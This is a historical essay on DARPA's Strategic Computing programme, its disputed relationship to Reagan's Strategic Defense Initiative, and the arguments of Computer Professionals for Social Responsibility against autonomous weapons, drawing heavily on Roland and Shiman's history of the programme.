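# Alex Roland on Strategic Computing, the Strategic Defense Initiative and the critics of autonomous weapons

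## The two programmes, the critics and Roland's book

Strategic Computing was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech, reason and plan. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced an effort to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars". Many people thought Strategic Computing was a front for SDI. A group of computer scientists opposed both programmes because they feared weapons that would act without a human decision and doubted that anyone could write software good enough to control them.

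*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) tells the history of the DARPA programme, largely from the inside. Alex Roland is a historian at Duke University, and Philip Shiman was the project's research associate. Their few pages on the critics touch on three claims: that Strategic Computing served SDI, that its machines would decide for themselves when to attack, and that the machines would fail. People often treated these as one claim, but a person could believe any one of them and reject the other two.

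### The plan of October 1983

The programme's founding document, DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983. *Strategic Computing* argued that several fields had become ready to advance at the same time. Manufacturers could put hundreds of thousands of transistors on a chip. Computer designers had workable ideas for parallel machines, which work on many parts of a problem at once. Researchers in artificial intelligence had built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying many if-then rules. DARPA proposed to develop all of these together, at a cost of $50 million in the first year and about $600 million over the first five.

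A diagram in the plan, which people in the programme came to call the pyramid, showed how the parts would fit together. Infrastructure such as networks and chip-making services was at the bottom. Above it were microelectronics, then computer architecture, then "intelligent" functions such as vision, speech and natural language. Military applications came next, just under the overall goal of a broad base of machine intelligence. Each layer depended on the one beneath it. For example, a driverless vehicle needs a program that can interpret camera images, that program needs a very fast computer, and a computer small enough to fit in the vehicle needs better chips.

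DARPA picked three first applications, one for each of the armed services. The Army's was the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Such vehicles might carry supplies, ammunition or weapons, but the planners worked out the example of a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own route, identify objects at its destination and report back. DARPA estimated that navigation alone would need an expert system of about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

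The Air Force's application, the pilot's associate, was an electronic assistant for a combat pilot. It would monitor the aircraft's systems, take spoken instructions in a noisy cockpit and handle routine tasks, so the pilot could concentrate on tactics.

For the Navy, DARPA planned a battle management system for a carrier battle group, meaning an aircraft carrier and the ships around it. The software would display the positions of both sides, suggest what the enemy intended, propose courses of action and simulate how each might turn out. Once the commander had chosen one, the software would draw up the operation plan and send it to those carrying it out. DARPA estimated that the system would need about 20,000 rules and a speed of 10 billion instructions per second, roughly 250 to 330 times that of the most powerful conventional computers of the day, which ran at 30 to 40 million.

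Roland and Shiman report that by 1987 the Navy was routinely using one of the battle management expert systems to track the readiness of its ships in the Pacific, and that the software did in ninety minutes what usually took the headquarters staff fifteen hours.

### Missile defence and the other "battle management"

Reagan announced the missile defence effort on television on 23 March 1983. In the *Address on Defense* (1983), he described a decision that offered "a new hope for our children in the 21st century". He hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the speech startled both Washington and Moscow, according to *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two governments had given up talk of missile defences when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

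In 1984 the Pentagon set up a separate office, the SDIO, to run the work. According to Roland and Shiman, officials gathered $1.6 billion of existing missile defence research from across the government and added $400 million of new money. The design of the finished defence stayed unsettled for years. In 1988 SDIO was planning a "phase one" system, with directed-energy weapons such as lasers to follow. The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in *SDI* that it would take several more years of research to learn whether anyone could build those later weapons.

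SDI also used the term "battle management", but with a quite different meaning. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a defence of SDI from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, applied it to the activities of sensors and weapons and to the links between the hardware and its commanders. If a Soviet missile left its silo, the software would have to find it in the sensor data, track it, assign a weapon that could reach it, and assign another if the first one missed. It would have to do this for every missile in the attack at the same time.

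Even SDIO had no settled definition of battle management. *Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3* (Balko, Albini and colleagues, 1988) records that in May 1987 an SDIO official asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute under contract to the Pentagon, to establish a working definition of the term and of the associated command and communications. The naval system would have offered plans for an officer to choose from, while the SDI system would have pointed weapons. Because both programmes used the term in their papers, a reader could easily suppose that DARPA was building the computer system that would run Star Wars, or that the Navy's planning aid would fire weapons.

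### Kahn, Cooper and the reason for the applications

DARPA added the military applications to its plans late. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office and one of the two designers of the protocols that carry internet traffic, came up with the idea for the programme. In September 1982 he proposed to spend between $648 million and $730 million over six years on microelectronics, supercomputers and artificial intelligence. The argument for the money was competition with Japan, whose government had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer project. Kahn expected only one or two specific applications to get far in that time. The aim was a strong technology base that would lead to uses nobody could yet describe. Kahn liked to compare the work to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers had known what they would find.

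Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981 to 1985, thought the idea was sound but the pitch was hopeless. He had tried it out privately on members of Congress and their aides, who were friendly but wanted a clear, hard-hitting case for so much new money. A robot scout or an electronic co-pilot meant much more to people outside computing than a "technology base" did, so Kahn's second draft, in May 1983, included a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an underwater vehicle. Cooper still found it too cerebral. In September, while Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper had it rewritten by Lynn Conway, a chip designer whom DARPA had just recruited from Xerox.

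The rewriting reversed the pyramid's logic. Kahn had expected better chips to make better computers possible, and better computers to make intelligent programs possible. In the October plan, the applications came first and set the requirements for everything below them. Kahn agreed to supply the timetables on condition that nobody's name appear on the document.

Roland and Shiman argue that the two men never reconciled these views and that the programme suffered for it throughout. The budget supports their argument, at least for the early years. DARPA allotted $6 million of the first year's $50 million to military applications, and $27 million of the $150 million planned for the third year. Spending on applications was to rise quickly only in the late 1980s. DARPA's plan thus promised weapons, but most of the early money was for computer research. Cooper needed Congress to read the plan as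 a weapons programme, and the critics read it that way too.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The main group of critics formed before the public heard of either programme. In October 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California, where Conway worked before she joined DARPA, began an electronic discussion about nuclear war and the role of computers in strategic weapons. At a meeting in June 1982 they adopted the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). They incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan's speech.

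Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, reconstructed the group's first decade from archives and interviews, and their dates agree with Roland's. They report that Severo Ornstein, a co-founder, had begun his career on military projects, including SAGE, the computer network that ran American air defence. The Xerox laboratory had a reputation as a place to do advanced computing without pressure to seek DARPA money. CPSR's founders were well placed to know how military software was developed. Because they spoke about it, the group could not get a booth at a major computing conference, and some members lost opportunities in a field that depended largely on military funding.

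CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, an older organisation of doctors against nuclear war. Like the doctors, its members would speak as experts on their own subject. As a non-profit, CPSR could educate the public but not lobby for particular laws. Members argued over whether to call military computing wrong or to stick to the technical case that it would not work. Finn and DuPont found that the early arguments were mostly technical, though a shared moral conviction lay behind them.

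The group soon made SDI its chief target and also opposed Strategic Computing. Terry Winograd, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and a former chair of CPSR, remembered CPSR as "basically a single-problem organization" in those first years. According to Roland and Shiman, the members were comfortable with Kahn, whose vagueness about applications suited them. The members distrusted Cooper, who was openly enthusiastic about Reagan's military build-up and had insisted on the applications that alarmed them.

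### How the book was made

DARPA commissioned the history. A member of the computing community approached Roland in March 1992 about a project that was to last three years. A first contract followed after months of dispute over who would control the findings, and the dispute resumed eighteen months later, when the contract came up for renewal. Duke University wanted the historians to deliver their own best effort, while DARPA's agents wanted a manuscript that they could accept or refuse. In 1995 a new head of the computing office, Howard Frank, decided to cancel the project because he thought that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. After some back and forth the funding ended, Roland stopped the project before its completion date, and he and Duke covered the shortfall.

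DARPA never refused the historians a file outright, but it never gave them complete access. Roland saw no sign of a cover-up. The best papers came from the garages, attics and basements of former employees. When the historians cited one document to the project's advisory board, the programme veterans on the board dismissed it as something cooked up for Congress. When asked, they could not name any programme document that could be taken at face value. The same caution applies to the October 1983 plan, which Cooper had commissioned to sell the programme. The plan is firm evidence of what DARPA promised but weaker evidence of what its managers meant to build.

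Shiman did most of the research and interviewing and drafted chapters 5, 7, 8 and 9. The main passage on the critics, pages 86 to 91, is in chapter 3, which Shiman did not draft. Two later findings that bear on the critics' case, about SDIO money on page 264 and "smart weapons" on page 269, are in Shiman's chapter 8. All this material takes up little of the book, and the index lists only six pages for CPSR in a text of about 330.

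The notes for those pages rely heavily on Jonathan Jacky, himself a critic, whose chapter on the programme appeared in the 1987 collection *Computers in Battle*. Roland and Shiman's paragraph on the circumstantial evidence for a link with SDI has a single note, which cites Jacky. Other sources include articles that CPSR members and Cooper exchanged in a computing journal in 1985, and interviews with Jacky and Winograd in 1994. The book is hard to dismiss as DARPA's official version because it takes much of the case against DARPA from an opponent. It also means that where Roland and Jacky agree, Roland may be relying on Jacky rather than confirming his account independently.

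Jonathan Bowen, a professor of computing, called Roland's book very inward looking in Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), and remarked in passing that the programme's name "has SDI connotations". John Alic, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, complained that the authors follow individuals more than policies and never give a plain verdict.

Alic also disputed Roland and Shiman's explanation of DARPA's interest in gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that withstands radiation better than silicon. Roland and Shiman attribute it to the need for electronics that would survive a nuclear explosion. According to Issues in Science and Technology, most observers thought DARPA had to work on something other than silicon because the Pentagon had given a different programme a near-monopoly on silicon chip research. The October plan gives Roland and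 Shiman some support, since in it DARPA reserved gallium arsenide for uses that needed both low power and resistance to radiation. Both reasons may have mattered. If Alic is right about the main one, though, DARPA's choice of material is weaker evidence of preparations for nuclear war than the critics supposed.

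## Was Strategic Computing a front for missile defence?

Critics who called Strategic Computing a front for SDI believed that the DARPA programme's real purpose was missile defence, and some believed that the Pentagon would hide part of SDI's cost in DARPA's computing budget. At one time or another, the two programmes had similar names, the same managers and a technology in common, and money passed between them, but few of these links are evidence of a front.

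Roland and Shiman call the evidence for a link "circumstantial but impressive". Congress first heard of Strategic Computing three weeks after Reagan's speech. In the October 1983 plan, DARPA said missile defence would need automated systems. A study of whether SDI was feasible, led by the former NASA administrator James Fletcher, devoted a whole volume to computing. Cooper linked the two programmes more than once in testimony to Congress, and in 1984 DARPA's research on gallium arsenide moved to SDI. Most of these items are easy to accept, but it is harder to decide what they prove.

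### The name and the timing

Cooper told the historians in a 1994 interview that he had named both programmes. He joined the Pentagon's discussions of missile defence after Reagan's speech and, by his account, came up with "Strategic Defense Initiative". In the same period he gave Kahn's proposal the title "Strategic Computing Initiative". In the Pentagon "strategic" usually refers to long-range nuclear forces, so it was an odd word for a programme about driverless vehicles and electronic co-pilots. "Initiative" was more ordinary. Officials in Washington used it for programmes that came with new money, and Cooper dropped it from DARPA's title in 1984 because it prompted Congress to ask for new results.

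The dates count against the idea that Strategic Computing was a front for missile defence. Kahn proposed the programme in September 1982, six months before Reagan's missile defence speech, which surprised most of Washington. Congress heard of the programme soon after the speech, but DARPA had to request its 1984 funding that spring anyway. In April 1983 Cooper discussed a first-year request for $50 million with the House Armed Services Committee. Anthony Battista, a leading member of the committee's staff, urged him to spend substantially more. Battista was worried about Japan, which he expected to do to American computing what it had done to the American car industry.

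The critics could more plausibly have argued that Reagan's speech changed a programme that already existed. Kahn's 1982 proposal was vague about military uses, and he added them only after the speech. But missile defence was not among the three uses in his draft of May 1983. Roland and Shiman found that the connections with SDI were "not yet clear" in that draft. It came closest to a connection in its title, "Strategic Computing and Survivability". "Survivability" referred to electronics that could withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which can destroy ordinary circuits.

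### What DARPA said the programme was for

DARPA's October 1983 plan brings up missile defence in a chapter on why the armed forces needed better computers. DARPA's planners wrote that existing computers could not reliably direct autonomous systems in unpredictable situations, and that commanders worried about what such systems would do as peace turned into war. They gave defence against nuclear missiles as an "extremely stressing example". Such a defence would have to react so quickly that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems".

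This passage is the best documentary evidence for a link, because it shows that DARPA thought of missile defence as a problem for machine intelligence in 1983. But it is only two sentences long, and DARPA did not then choose missile defence as one of its three applications.

Most of the military argument in the plan is about conventional war. Its main example of the faults of existing computers is a radar meant to track attacking aircraft. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent in groups of four planes that suddenly split in four directions, and the radar lost all of them. The solution was simple, but nobody in the field could change the program, so specialists had to write and test new software at home and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA also promised new defences against "massed forces", a phrase that suggests Soviet armies in Europe more than missiles.

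The Fletcher study is weaker evidence, because any defence against thousands of missiles would have needed a great deal of computing, whether or not DARPA had a programme in machine intelligence. A report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, supports the critics more strongly. Cooper and his superior Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, had paid for the board to study military uses of new-generation computers. In December 1984 the board endorsed DARPA's three applications and also ballistic missile defence, although SDIO was by then responsible for that work.

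So some well-informed people expected the same kind of computer to serve both purposes. Missile defence was a plausible use for what DARPA hoped to build, as were logistics and electronic warfare, which the board also recommended. But this is far from enough to show that missile defence was the reason for the programme.

The behaviour of Congress points the same way. In 1985 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended cutting $42 million from the $142 million the administration wanted for Strategic Computing in the next fiscal year. A group of senators got the money restored. One of them was Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent of SDI, who presumably did not see Strategic Computing as part of it.

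### The split of 1984

For a while, DARPA housed both programmes. It was one of the main supporters of missile defence research and could well have ended up running SDI. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper did not want the job. He thought SDI would not work, would take money from better projects, and would bring political attention to an agency that preferred to avoid it. DeLauer also doubted that SDI would work. The White House sensed the opposition inside the Pentagon and gave SDI an independent office to protect it from a hostile bureaucracy.

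Cooper moved $300 million of missile defence research from DARPA to SDIO. This was almost a fifth of the $1.6 billion of existing work that officials combined to form SDI. DARPA's Directed Energy Office lost so much that it disappeared from the agency's budget in 1985. DARPA's total budget fell in Strategic Computing's first year, even though the programme had brought in new money. Cooper told Congress that the transfer was "one of the most spectacular transitions of technology in DARPA history". Ten years later he told the historians that he had "dumped" as many of the SDI technologies as he could.

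Cooper's account of his motives calls for some caution. Roland and Shiman cite only one source for his doubts and DeLauer's, the 1994 interview in which he also claimed to have named both programmes. By 1994 nobody had built the missile shield, and Cooper had nothing to lose by saying that he had never believed in it. He had defended SDI before the Senate at the time when, by his own account, he doubted it.

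The transfer is stronger evidence than the interview because it does not depend on anyone's memory. Its size is less certain, since Roland and Shiman give $300 million in one chapter and $400 million in their conclusion. The larger figure may be a mistake, because officials also added $400 million in new money to SDI.

Either figure counts against the theory that Strategic Computing was a front. If the Pentagon had wanted to hide the cost of missile defence in DARPA's budget, it could have left the research there. Instead, Cooper moved it to an office whose whole budget was openly for SDI.

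### Gallium arsenide

The gallium arsenide research went to SDIO with the rest, and it is the clearest case of a technology that both programmes wanted. Kahn had put it at the centre of the microelectronics work in his draft of May 1983, which proposed one or more pilot production lines, each able to make 100 wafers a week. (A wafer is the thin disc on which manufacturers make chips.) Gallium arsenide chips could be faster than silicon ones, but their greatest attraction was their resistance to electromagnetic pulse, which the designers of space-based weapons needed.

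DARPA also had other uses for gallium arsenide chips. The naval battle management system would depend on satellites for intelligence and communications, and Roland and Shiman report that the October plan called for gallium arsenide in the satellites' signal processors. Satellites need electronics that use little power and withstand radiation, whether they support naval operations or aim lasers at missiles, so the choice of material doesn't show which use DARPA had in mind.

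In fiscal 1984 microelectronics received 29.8 per cent of Strategic Computing's $49.1 million, mostly for gallium arsenide pilot lines. DARPA had committed itself to an expensive joint venture with the aerospace company Rockwell International to build a large pilot line. Cooper transferred the gallium arsenide work out of DARPA partly to take this obligation off its future budgets, but he later regretted it. According to Roland and Shiman, he had wanted to keep gallium arsenide and avoid SDI, but he lost the gallium arsenide work when he unloaded SDI.

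DARPA planned to spend $95 million on Strategic Computing in 1985 but spent $68.2 million, 28 per cent less. Roland and Shiman attribute the shortfall largely to the transfer of gallium arsenide and other strategic work. They also give a 1985 budget of $72 million and note that DARPA eventually reported spending $62.9 million, so the exact shortfall is unclear, but it was at least about a quarter of the planned budget.

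The damage to microelectronics lasted longer. By the end of fiscal 1986, microelectronics accounted for only 4 per cent of the programme's spending. DARPA still had a part in a second gallium arsenide pilot line and a few smaller projects, but microelectronics no longer had its own layer in the pyramid. Strategic Computing had lost the work within about a year of the plan because it overlapped with SDI's.

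### SDIO's money

Strategic Computing lost more money because of SDI in 1986. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. He exempted SDI, so the rest of the Pentagon also had to absorb SDI's share of the cuts. Congress had already ordered a separate reduction in military research. Together the cuts reduced Strategic Computing's budget from the $142 million the administration had requested to $116 million, of which Congress had set aside $12 million for a new computing centre at Syracuse University.

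The work on computer architecture, which developed parallel machines, suffered most. Its 1986 budget dropped from about $40 million in January to less than $25 million by August. Stephen Squires, who ran the architecture work, protected the prototype machines and made nearly all the cuts in software, development tools and performance studies, whose budget fell from $20.8 million to $6.2 million.

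Squires also asked SDIO to fund his projects. In return, he offered to help with its troubled computer architecture programme. He called the arrangement "a $20 million seat on the board". According to Roland and Shiman, SDIO provided $15.2 million in fiscal 1987 and raised its contribution every year, for a total of $209.2 million by fiscal 1992.

Some of the money paid for software and benchmarking (standard tests of how fast different machines run), which both offices wanted. Some went to prototype machines at IBM, Encore, Carnegie Mellon University and the Harris Corporation. SDIO paid $5.8 million of one three-year, $7.8 million contract with IBM, and DARPA paid the other $2 million. DARPA also placed at least sixteen copies of the second Connection Machine, a computer with about 65,000 small processors, with various organisations. SDIO or the Navy paid for some of these.

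These sums were large for the architecture work, whose budget for the year stood at $20.7 million in January 1987. SDIO's contribution for that year was equal to almost three-quarters of that. But the $209.2 million total is what SDIO intended to pay over six years, a caveat that Roland and Shiman do not give. Their figures come from an SDIO directive revised in October 1986, when fiscal 1987 had just begun, and they cite no record that SDIO paid the later instalments. If it did, missile defence money supported a good part of Strategic Computing's most successful research in the late 1980s.

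Even so, the payments are poor evidence that the programme was a front from the start. Squires made the deal three years after DARPA published its plan, and he needed it partly because SDI's exemption had made his own cuts worse. Critics had feared that DARPA's budget would conceal some of SDI's costs, but SDIO ended up paying some of DARPA's. When Squires chose which projects to save, he favoured those with the widest range of possible uses and did not refocus the programme on missile defence.

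Possible secret funding leaves a gap in the financial evidence that is hard to close. The historians heard, but had no documents to confirm, that secret funds had passed in and out of Strategic Computing's budget. Elias Kallis, a former director of programme management in DARPA's computing office, estimated that about as much secret money had come in as had gone out. If he was right, the public total of about $1 billion is roughly correct. His estimate does not show what the secret money was for. Nothing suggests that it was for missile defence, but the historians never had full access to DARPA's files and could not rule it out.

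### The book's verdicts

Roland and Shiman describe the relationship differently in different places. Early on, they call SDI "the sister program" of Strategic Computing. In a note to the same chapter, they write that the two programmes' paths later converged but that the relationship was "never what the critics feared at the outset". After describing Squires's deal, they say that Strategic Computing, if it was not SDI's cat's-paw, at least became its "helpmate".

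They go furthest in their conclusion, where they write that "no evidence has come to light" that the relationship the critics feared existed. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier description of the evidence as impressive. "No direct evidence" would have been more accurate. The circumstantial evidence was reasonable grounds for suspicion in 1983, when outsiders could see two programmes with similar names, one agency involved in both, and a director who linked them in public. Those outsiders could not have known that Cooper was about to give the missile defence work away.

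Roland and Shiman also conclude that Strategic Computing did little work aimed directly at strategic defence before Squires's deal, and that SDI distorted the programme mainly through the exemption from the 1986 cuts. The budget figures support both conclusions, although the loss of gallium arsenide in 1984 also distorted the programme.

### A link of ideas

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the two programmes belonged together. Both assumed that the United States could answer a military threat with computers that did not yet exist, and that war was becoming too fast and complicated for people to manage without them. If those assumptions were mistaken or dangerous, it hardly mattered which office funded the work. Strategic Computing was also only a small part of the Pentagon's work on artificial intelligence, so showing that it had no hidden purpose would be little evidence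 of where the rest was heading.

Jacky's web page *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, which introduces his writings of the 1980s, is closer to this objection than to the theory of a front. He describes Strategic Computing as "another military project" of the SDI years that aimed to put artificial intelligence and other unproven technology into weapons. He complains that DARPA, once a benevolent sponsor of general research, had become militant and politicised. Jacky wrote the 1987 chapter from which Roland and Shiman took the circumstantial evidence, but his own summary of that chapter treats the programmes as separate.

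Roland and Shiman do not really answer the objection. Their conclusion covers money, offices and the opinions of officials, none of which bears on whether the two programmes shared a mistaken idea. Elsewhere they provide evidence for the objection. They write that Cooper tied Kahn's vision to Reagan's military build-up, and that DeLauer saw Strategic Computing as a contribution to Reagan's Cold War agenda. They even compare the programme with SDI as "a technological fix to the Cold War". DARPA's remark about missile defence in the October plan also supports the objection, because it shows the agency's planners reasoning about nuclear missiles in the same terms as about other fast-moving battles.

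The objection is too broad, because many military projects of the 1980s depended on faith in future computers and had little else in common. If Cooper's later account is true, he and DeLauer backed Strategic Computing while doubting missile defence, so it was possible to believe in machines that could see and plan without believing in a missile shield. People who disliked both programmes could object to what the machines might do without human orders, and doubt that the software would work, whether or not the programmes were connected.

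## Weapons that act without a human decision

CPSR argued that any computer scientist who took part in Strategic Computing was complicit in building autonomous killing machines, even one who only designed a chip, wrote software or worked on theories of the mind for DARPA. As Roland and Shiman report the argument, military applications drove the programme, those applications would become weapons, and the weapons would select their own targets. The members objected to such machines both because they would kill and because no person would decide whom they attacked.

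Some critics called the machines "killer robots", as did Newsweek in a story headed "Birth of the Killer Robots". Other critics also raised the military purpose of the research. Jonathan Tucker described the programme as a double-edged sword in *Computing the Future*, a 1985 magazine issue from Science for the People.

### Applications and research

On paper, the applications did drive the research. DARPA's October 1983 plan assigned vision to the Autonomous Land Vehicle, speech recognition to the pilot's associate, and natural language to the Navy's planning software. All three were also meant to drive work on expert systems. The military had paid for most American research in artificial intelligence since about 1960. But according to *Computing, research, and war*, a later article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, it did not tie that research to specific objectives and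 products until the 1980s.

The main objection to CPSR's claim is that Kahn wanted to build a broad technology base and used the applications mostly to get funding. Roland and Shiman quote Peter Denning, a past president of the ACM, who thought DARPA wanted to rebuild academic computer science and adopted visions of computer-based defences to win the Pentagon's support.

Later events mostly support Kahn. DARPA's plan did not explain how chip designers would learn what a vehicle or a cockpit needed. After the budget cuts of 1986, the teams working on battle management (planning) and the Autonomous Land Vehicle did not get the parallel computers they had expected. Squires realised that some machines meant for artificial intelligence, including the Connection Machine, would also be good at ordinary numerical work, and he encouraged their builders to adapt them. This moved the machines away from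 the work the applications had needed them for.

Kahn's answer helps only a researcher who minds what the programme is for, not one who minds where the results end up, because general-purpose technology is also useful to people who build weapons. Texas Instruments made a speech recogniser with a 200-word vocabulary, and pilots tested it in F-16 fighters. Carnegie Mellon University developed an expert system called the Combat Action Team, which the Navy sent to the western Pacific for six months on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. The university's researchers neither had nor wanted security clearances, so they had to guess what information the Navy would use and work with false data. The Navy's laboratory removed everything secret before returning a version to them. The system was not an autonomous weapon, but the researchers had helped to build a combat system without seeing the secret information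 in it, which is close to what CPSR had warned of.

CPSR's members were at ease with Kahn, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that all research for DARPA eventually leads to killing machines. If that were true, his vagueness about applications should not have reassured them. Their attitude suggests that they objected less to the research itself than to what Cooper wanted from it.

### A scout or a robot tank

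The Autonomous Land Vehicle was officially a scout, but the critics expected it to become a robot tank. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called it "a sort of traveling free fire zone". The critics asked who would write its rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may shoot, and whether any computer could recognise friendly troops in its gun sights or women and children in its path.

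DARPA used "autonomous" in a more limited sense. The scout it planned would find its own way and identify objects, but it would not choose targets.

The critics' suspicion was still reasonable. The planners had said that such vehicles might carry weapons, and a robot tank, like a scout, would have to find its way and identify objects. If a scout mistakes a bus for a tank, it sends back a wrong report, which an officer may be able to check, but an armed vehicle that makes the same mistake could kill the passengers. Somebody would have to decide to fit the gun and let the computer fire it, but much of the difficult technology would already exist by then, so it made sense to ask about rules of engagement early.

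In the next few years, contractors transferred parts of the vehicle's vision and reasoning systems to two military vehicles that a human operator drove remotely. FMC based one on the M113, a tracked troop carrier, and General Dynamics developed the other from the Commando Scout. Both ran successfully at a test site in Denver in 1986.

The Army showed more interest in AirLand Battle Management, a later addition to Strategic Computing, than in the driverless vehicle. It was planning software, like the Navy's battle management system, and one part of it would plan artillery fire. DARPA hoped it would cut the time an army corps needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. Commanders could use the time saved to question the plan, but if they used it to attack sooner, they might approve a plan they had barely examined. Even software that only gave advice could therefore weaken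 human control.

### The "smart weapons" of 1986

In the summer of 1986 DARPA began a "smart weapons" project that came much closer to what the critics feared. DARPA planned an Autonomous Air Vehicle, which would fly into enemy territory and launch both smart and ordinary bombs at a target, and an "intelligent munition", which was the smart bomb itself. It awarded contracts to seven teams, led by large defence companies such as Lockheed, Northrop and General Dynamics. Roland and Shiman write that these machines would locate and attack targets far behind enemy lines, as CPSR had claimed the land vehicle would eventually do.

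The project also supports CPSR's claim that applications drove the research, because here a weapon set the direction of work near the bottom of the pyramid. The land vehicle's computer could take up 6 to 15 cubic feet. The weapons needed one of less than 20 cubic inches, at least 500 times smaller, that could perform 50 to 100 million arithmetic operations a second. DARPA called it the "soupcan computer", and its microelectronics programme turned to the dense chip packaging this required, although budget cuts for 1987 affected DARPA's research on advanced packaging.

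CPSR was right about where the programme was heading. Less than three years after DARPA published a plan for a scout, a co-pilot and a planning aid, it was paying companies to develop machines to find and attack targets. DARPA did this by starting a separate project with an explicitly military goal, led by defence contractors, rather than by turning a supposedly harmless vehicle into a weapon, as CPSR had expected. University researchers who worked on computer vision were connected to the project only indirectly.

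It is less clear that the new weapons would have chosen their own targets. A machine sent to attack any tank it came across would choose its target, but one sent to find and bomb a bridge that an officer had picked before take-off would not, even if it flew there and released its bombs without further orders. Roland and Shiman's description fits either case. They also describe goals and contracts rather than a working weapon.

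Two other additions to the programme helped people find targets. One searched radar images of the battlefield, which arrived faster than intelligence officers could study them. The other, partly funded by the CIA, searched aerial and satellite photographs for submarines at naval bases and bombers at airfields. An analyst would be the first to receive any mistaken result. But a program that could identify targets for an analyst might one day identify them for a weapon, so the critics had reason to worry about research on computer vision even when its immediate use was harmless.

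### The president and the boost phase

In missile defence there might be no time for a human decision. A defence could be most effective in the boost phase, the first minutes of a missile's flight, when its engines are burning and it is easiest to detect. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (1984) records a hearing on 25 April 1984 at which the Democratic senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden questioned Cooper about this.

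According to Roland and Shiman, the senators asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire defensive weapons in space, and whether anyone could realistically notify the president in time for an informed decision. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. When they persisted, he became irritated, called Tsongas's argument spurious, and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden told Cooper that he did not want SDI "in the hands of a man like you".

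The answer to the senators' question depends on how much time is left for the president to decide. The defenders have only the minutes in which the missile's engines burn. In that time, sensors must detect the launch, officers or computers must rule out a false alarm, and a weapon must reach the missile. Someone also has to find the president, explain the situation and get an answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the engines burn for five minutes, detection and checking take two, and the weapon needs one, which leaves two minutes. If an officer takes both of them to get the president to a telephone, the president has no time to decide. A missile with a shorter boost phase would leave even less time.

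A president could give permission in advance, perhaps during a crisis, but computers would then decide whether an attack had begun. If the defence instead waited until the missiles' engines had stopped, it would lose its best chance of finding them.

Cooper was right that nobody had yet designed the system. But planners at his own agency had answered much of the question six months earlier, when they wrote that missile defence would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. He could have defended that answer by pointing out that a computer that fires a defensive weapon at an imaginary missile does far less damage than one that launches a nuclear missile by mistake.

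CPSR feared that a software error could start a nuclear war. With purely defensive weapons, something else would also have to go wrong. For example, Soviet leaders might mistake the shots for the start of an attack on their satellites. This is plausible because a weapon that could hit a missile might also be able to hit a satellite.

Roland and Shiman write that CPSR members concluded from the hearing that they did not want Cooper in charge of Strategic Computing either. That judgement of Cooper is understandable, but the senators were asking about SDI. Strategic Computing's scout vehicle and naval planning aid did not have to act within a few minutes of a missile launch. A fighter pilot might have only seconds, so the pilot's associate was the original application most likely to tempt designers to let the machine act before the pilot did.

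In March 1984 the trade paper Electronic News reported that Pentagon officials had told Congress to expect people and computers to be "collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, copied the report to an online discussion group on artificial intelligence. The senators wanted to know who would have the final say, and the word "collaborators" leaves that open.

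### The exchange of 1985

In February 1985 three CPSR members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of Strategic Computing in Communications of the ACM. Smith had been CPSR's first president, and Suchman had been a co-director of its Palo Alto chapter. Cooper replied in the March issue, and James Gawn, David Benson and Ornstein answered him in August. Roland and Shiman cite this exchange as evidence that the Senate hearing had turned CPSR against Cooper. The cover of Computers and People (1985), another computing magazine, advertised an assessment of the plan by Ornstein, Smith and Suchman.

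The two sides disagreed most about artificial intelligence. Cooper had told Congress in June 1983 that the military had little use for supercomputers that only did numerical calculations. He wanted machines that could work with symbols, which he thought would finally fulfil the promise of artificial intelligence. These machines alarmed CPSR most. Ornstein said that the field had been "full of false promises and hype", and he and Winograd thought computers too unreliable and unpredictable to control nuclear weapons. Jacky thought the Pentagon's replies to its critics were "blustering" and the computer scientists who defended the programme were evasive.

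CPSR's warnings about artificial intelligence hype and robot tanks were hard to combine, because the tanks would not work if the technology was hype, and effective tanks would mean the field was keeping at least some of its promises. A critic could consistently fear both only by assuming that the Pentagon might use such weapons before they worked properly. This fear was reasonable, but it makes the case against autonomy depend on the machines' mistakes, whereas someone who believes that only a person should decide to kill would object even to a robot that made no mistakes.

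CPSR's public arguments seldom went that far. Finn and DuPont found that Suchman often led the internal debate over whether to object on moral or purely technical grounds. In the group's first newsletter, Suchman and John Larson described local meetings as a place to discuss the morality of technologies for global war. In public, members would comment on the role of computers in nuclear weapons. This let them speak with professional authority, but DARPA could then treat much of their criticism as a list of engineering problems to solve.

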